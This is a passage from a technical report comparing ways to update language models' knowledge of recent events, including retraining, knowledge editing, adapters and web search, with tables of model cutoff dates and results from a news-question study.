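The method that works best for adding true facts may therefore also make false ones hardest to correct. If a developer includes a mistaken news report among the texts it rewrites for an update, the model may repeat the error when challenged as consistently as it repeats the true reports. The risk is greatest with recent events, because early reports are often wrong.

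Another round of training on documents with the correct information might easily replace the falsehood, even if arguing with the model does not. Neither study tried this. It would be a more useful test for developers because they, unlike users, can retrain the model.

### What the experiments have not measured

None of the experiments discussed so far both compares full retraining with knowledge editing on the same recent events and scores confident fabrication. ParallelEvents comes closest because it tests editing and training on the same events and measures abstention, but it omits full retraining and does not record how confident the wrong answers were. Of the other candidates, the time-incremental study by Öncel and colleagues made models choose an answer, the comparison of Mistral Small with PLLuM did not keep post-training the same, and Anand's study of edited models tested facts the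 models already knew.

The table lists what researchers have measured for each method on the five groups of questions that a full test needs. A dash means none of these experiments measured that method on that group. ParallelEvents combines untaught details and invented events in one abstention score, so the score appears in both columns. No cell shows how often a model confidently fabricates an answer.

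| Method | Taught facts | Consequences | Untaught facts | Invented events or things | Pre-cutoff controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Perplexity on new web text | – | – | – | Perplexity, general tests |
| Continued pretraining | Accuracy | Accuracy | Forced-choice accuracy; abstention in one small test | Abstention in one small test | Accuracy |
| Fine-tuning on questions or responses | Accuracy | Accuracy | Abstention, but on older facts | Abstention | Accuracy |
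| SYNAPSE | Accuracy | Accuracy | Abstention | Abstention | Accuracy, token probability |
| Knowledge editing | Accuracy, confidence | Accuracy | Abstention, with much incoherent output | Abstention, with much incoherent output | Accuracy, confidence |
| Retrieval or facts in the prompt | Accuracy | Accuracy | – | – | Accuracy |

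## Choosing a method and combining it with search

People who need a model to know about recent events often have little choice of method. Only those with access to a model's weights can retrain or edit it, and the companies behind the largest models keep the weights private. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a product page for one of the company's strongest models, says that the model supports web search and file search but not fine-tuning. Customers of such a model are limited to what it learned before its cutoff and any newer text that they or a search engine add to the prompt.

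### What developers disclose

The table compares stated cutoffs with release dates, counting the gap from the end of the cutoff month.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Released | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | January 2025 | November 18, 2025 | 10 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 9, 2026 | 4 months |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | March 2026 | July 21, 2026 | 4 months |
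| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 2 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | September 2, 2026 | 5 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 8, 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | November 9, 2026 | 4 months |

The Claude cutoffs come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, *Claude Fable 5.1* and *Models overview*. *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, dates the release of Fable 5.2. For GPT-6 Astra, the table uses the launch date on Amazon's cloud service, from AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*. The Gemini cutoffs come from Google's *Gemini models* and from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). The Gemini release dates come from Google's notes for developers, which also announce the newer Gemini 4 Argon, released on October 13, but give no cutoff for it.

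A newer model does not always have newer knowledge. Fable 5.2 has the same cutoff as Fable 5.1. Google released three Flash models within about six weeks, and the first and last both have a cutoff of March 2026. A model's knowledge also becomes more out of date the longer the model stays in use. Anthropic will keep Fable 5.1 available until at least September 2027, when its knowledge will be 14 months old.

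A single cutoff date may also not apply to every subject. Google DeepMind warns that in some domains, Gemini 3.8 Flash's knowledge may stop at January 2025, 19 months before its release. This pattern, like the two drops in Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on news questions, would fit an older model that was updated on selected subjects. *FinCutBench* covers only finance, so although its results agree with Google's stated cutoff, the model's knowledge of other subjects may still stop earlier.

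Anthropic's overview, OpenAI's page and the Gemini 3.8 Flash model card don't mention knowledge editing. This is only weak evidence that the companies don't use it, because the same documents don't explain whether newer knowledge came from full retraining, continued pretraining or something else. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 describes the training data only as a "proprietary mix" of public web text, other datasets and synthetic data. The three product documents also don't show whether an update made a model less likely to abstain.

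### Search for recent events

Developers mostly rely on search to cover the months after the cutoff. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a large test of this approach. For two weeks in February 2026, researchers wrote 150 multiple-choice questions a day from that day's BBC reporting, 25 for each of six regional services, for a total of 2,100. They put each question to six chatbots the same day, so the models could not have learned the answers in training.

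Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%. The average for all six chatbots was about 88%. When they had to write their own answers, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on average and by 11 to 13 points for the best systems. Most of the models in the table above are newer than those tested and may do better.

Most mistakes began with the search. When a chatbot found the right article, it almost always gave the right answer. In 38.8% of the wrong answers, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7%, it had answered from a source on the same topic that gave different facts. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians made up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but one chatbot found an English-language industry site and answered 10%. A user would have trouble noticing this error, since the figure is specific and comes from a real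 source. Accuracy averaged 79.3% on the Hindi questions and between 88.9% and 91.3% on questions from the other five services.

Search also depends on which sites an AI company is allowed to read. The BBC restricts automated copying by AI companies. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of responses, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Search engines find BBC articles easily, so results could be worse for news that only a small outlet covers.

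The researchers then changed one detail in some of the US and Canadian questions, so that each contained a false premise. Four chatbots that had scored between 88% and 96% on questions without one scored between 19% (GPT-5) and 70% (Grok 4). Noticing the error did not guarantee a right answer. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but got only 55% of the final answers right, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% and got 46% right. Grok 4 flagged only 59%, but it often found the correct facts by searching anyway. If the test used 100 questions (25 a day for four days), each score has a margin of error of up to 10 points, but GPT-5's result is still clearly the worst. Anyone running a similar test should score the final answer separately from any warning.

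### Whether to leave the weights alone

If search can supply recent facts, a developer might not need to change the weights. He, Song and Sun (2025) make this case for small updates in *Knowledge Updating?*, where they propose selective contextual reasoning (SCR), the method that did best in Ren and colleagues' tests. The developer stores new facts as text. When a question arrives, a search program picks the most relevant facts, and the model judges whether they bear on the question. If they do, they go into the prompt. Otherwise, the model answers without them, which keeps the new text from interfering with unrelated answers.

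One objection He and colleagues raise is that editing rests on a disputed theory. ROME and its successors assume that feed-forward layers store facts, but other research suggests that facts are spread across the attention layers too, in which case changing one place will disturb many facts. A developer also can't list everything that follows from a new fact. A change of president, for example, changes the right answer to a question about which school the president's grandchild attends. A model with the new fact in its prompt can work out some of these consequences. Since the news already exists as text, He and colleagues also question whether anyone needs to convert it into weights.

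In tests on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, none of ten editing methods did well on all four measures, which were new facts, rewordings of them, their consequences and unrelated facts. This is a strong case against editing but a weaker one against continued pretraining, which teaches a model background as well as individual facts.

The main objection to search is that the old model, or the system that routes its questions, still has to detect that a question needs newer information. In the Maduro case, ChatGPT did not. CJR points out that companies don't disclose how this routing works. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used less computing power on it. CJR considers such failures a product defect, because the companies advertise search as the way to keep answers current.

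After that, the search has to find the right document, and the model has to believe it:

share answered from the right document = P(searches) × P(finds the document) × P(follows it)

If these probabilities were 0.9, 0.9 and 0.95, their product would be 0.77. For the other 23% of questions about recent events, the model would rely on its memory or on the wrong document. Whether it then abstains or invents something depends on its training. SCR does not remove this problem, because its filter checks whether a stored fact is relevant, not whether the model's own knowledge is out of date. If nobody has stored the new fact, the model gives its old answer without warning.

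Changing the weights can make the last of the three probabilities better or worse. Anand found that models became worse at choosing between documents and memory after 1,000 edits. In ParallelEvents, however, a model trained on the events did even better when its prompt included the relevant facts. The evidence favors training on documents at long intervals and using search in between, with few or no edits.

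### One urgent correction

Suppose a regulator warns that a common painkiller is dangerous for people with kidney disease, but a chatbot still recommends it to them. The best response is to put the warning in the system prompt or in a store of corrections that the system checks before each answer. This takes minutes, and deleting the text undoes it. It is also more reliable than editing the model, judging by Ren and colleagues' tests of SCR.

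A prompt can hold only a limited number of corrections, and models give up a fact from the prompt more readily when a user argues with it. The corrections also reach only the products whose prompts the developer controls, so someone who has downloaded the weights will not receive them.

An edit may be worth trying when a model runs offline and nobody can be sure what the prompt will contain. The developer should first save a copy of the weights that the edit will change. In Llama 3.1 8B, ROME changes one matrix, which takes up about 120 megabytes at two bytes per weight. Restoring the copy removes the edit exactly, whereas reconstructing the original weights from the edited ones often fails.

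Before release, the developer should pay most attention to how the model answers questions that depend on the taught fact. Users are more likely to ask what a parent with kidney disease can take for a sore back than whether the regulator has issued a warning. After an edit, the developer should also check perplexity.

### A few hundred facts about one event

A legal advice service might need its model to answer questions about a new trade treaty, including its signatories, tariffs, exceptions and dates. Editing is a poor fit, because all the facts about the treaty would be stored under the same key and interfere with each other. The service should start by making the treaty and some reliable commentary searchable. Exact dates and percentages are safer in a document than in the weights, and staff can correct the document when the treaty changes.

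Search works less well when an answer depends on several facts stored in different places. Keeping whole sections of the treaty together, instead of splitting them into single facts, should help. Search is also weak on questions about the treaty's effects, such as what it will do to steel prices. In ParallelEvents, trained models answered such questions much better.

If those questions matter, the developer can also train a LoRA adapter on rewritten versions of the documents and on examples that teach the model to abstain when asked about details the documents leave out. This takes more work, and someone has to check the rewritten text for errors. Without the abstention examples, the model would be more likely to guess.

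A developer can make the update reversible by keeping the adapter separate from the main weights. To withdraw a false claim, the developer must both remove the adapter and correct the stored documents. If they correct only the documents, the model may still repeat the claim whenever the search fails.

Testing here should focus on facts the model was not taught, especially missing details of an event it was taught about. A model that has learned 300 facts about a treaty may well invent another, such as which minister signed first. Questions about unrelated news would not reveal this.

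### A year of news

Continued pretraining, followed by a repeat of the post-training, is the natural choice for adding a year of news, because nobody can pick out and check every fact in it. At the rate in Li and colleagues' experiments, twelve monthly updates would take about a sixth of the tokens needed to retrain one model from scratch. Full retraining makes more sense if the developer also wants a new tokenizer or a larger network.

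However, the model may miss events that few articles cover and may pick up false reports, and it will forget some older answers. The newest facts will be a few months old by the time post-training and safety tests are finished, so the assistant will still need search.

Undoing the update means going back to the previous version and losing the whole year's training. Saving a copy after each month's training would limit the loss. No method reliably removes one false report without retraining, so a developer who finds one later should treat it as an urgent correction and put the right information in the prompt.

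This kind of update can change every weight, so the developer should check the pre-cutoff control questions most closely. As well as the average score, the developer should count the questions that the model answered correctly before the update but gets wrong after it.

Customers of a closed model face a similar change whenever the company replaces it. OpenAI offers fixed snapshots, which let a customer stay on one version. In October 2026, Google instead began automatically sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A business that relied on the older model could therefore have started using the newer one without changing anything, and would have needed to repeat its tests.

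### The order of the steps

Before changing anything, the developer should save the model and run all five groups of questions on it with search switched off, to get a baseline.

Developers should add new knowledge before post-training. Otherwise, training on documents can undo what the assistant has learned about when to decline a question. This order also lets developers check the old post-training examples against what the updated model can recall. The new post-training examples should include some facts the model already knows, as well as questions about events the update did not cover, with abstentions as the answers.

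If the developer still wants to edit individual facts, they should do so after post-training, since fine-tuning tends to weaken edits. They should then add search and the rules for when the model uses it.

The developer should test abstention last, because every earlier step can change it. In ParallelEvents, even the order of the training examples made a large difference. The test should use untaught facts and invented events, first with search off, then with it on, and then with a search that returns only an outdated article. If the confident fabrication rate has risen and the developer trains the model again to lower it, they have to repeat the whole test on the new version.
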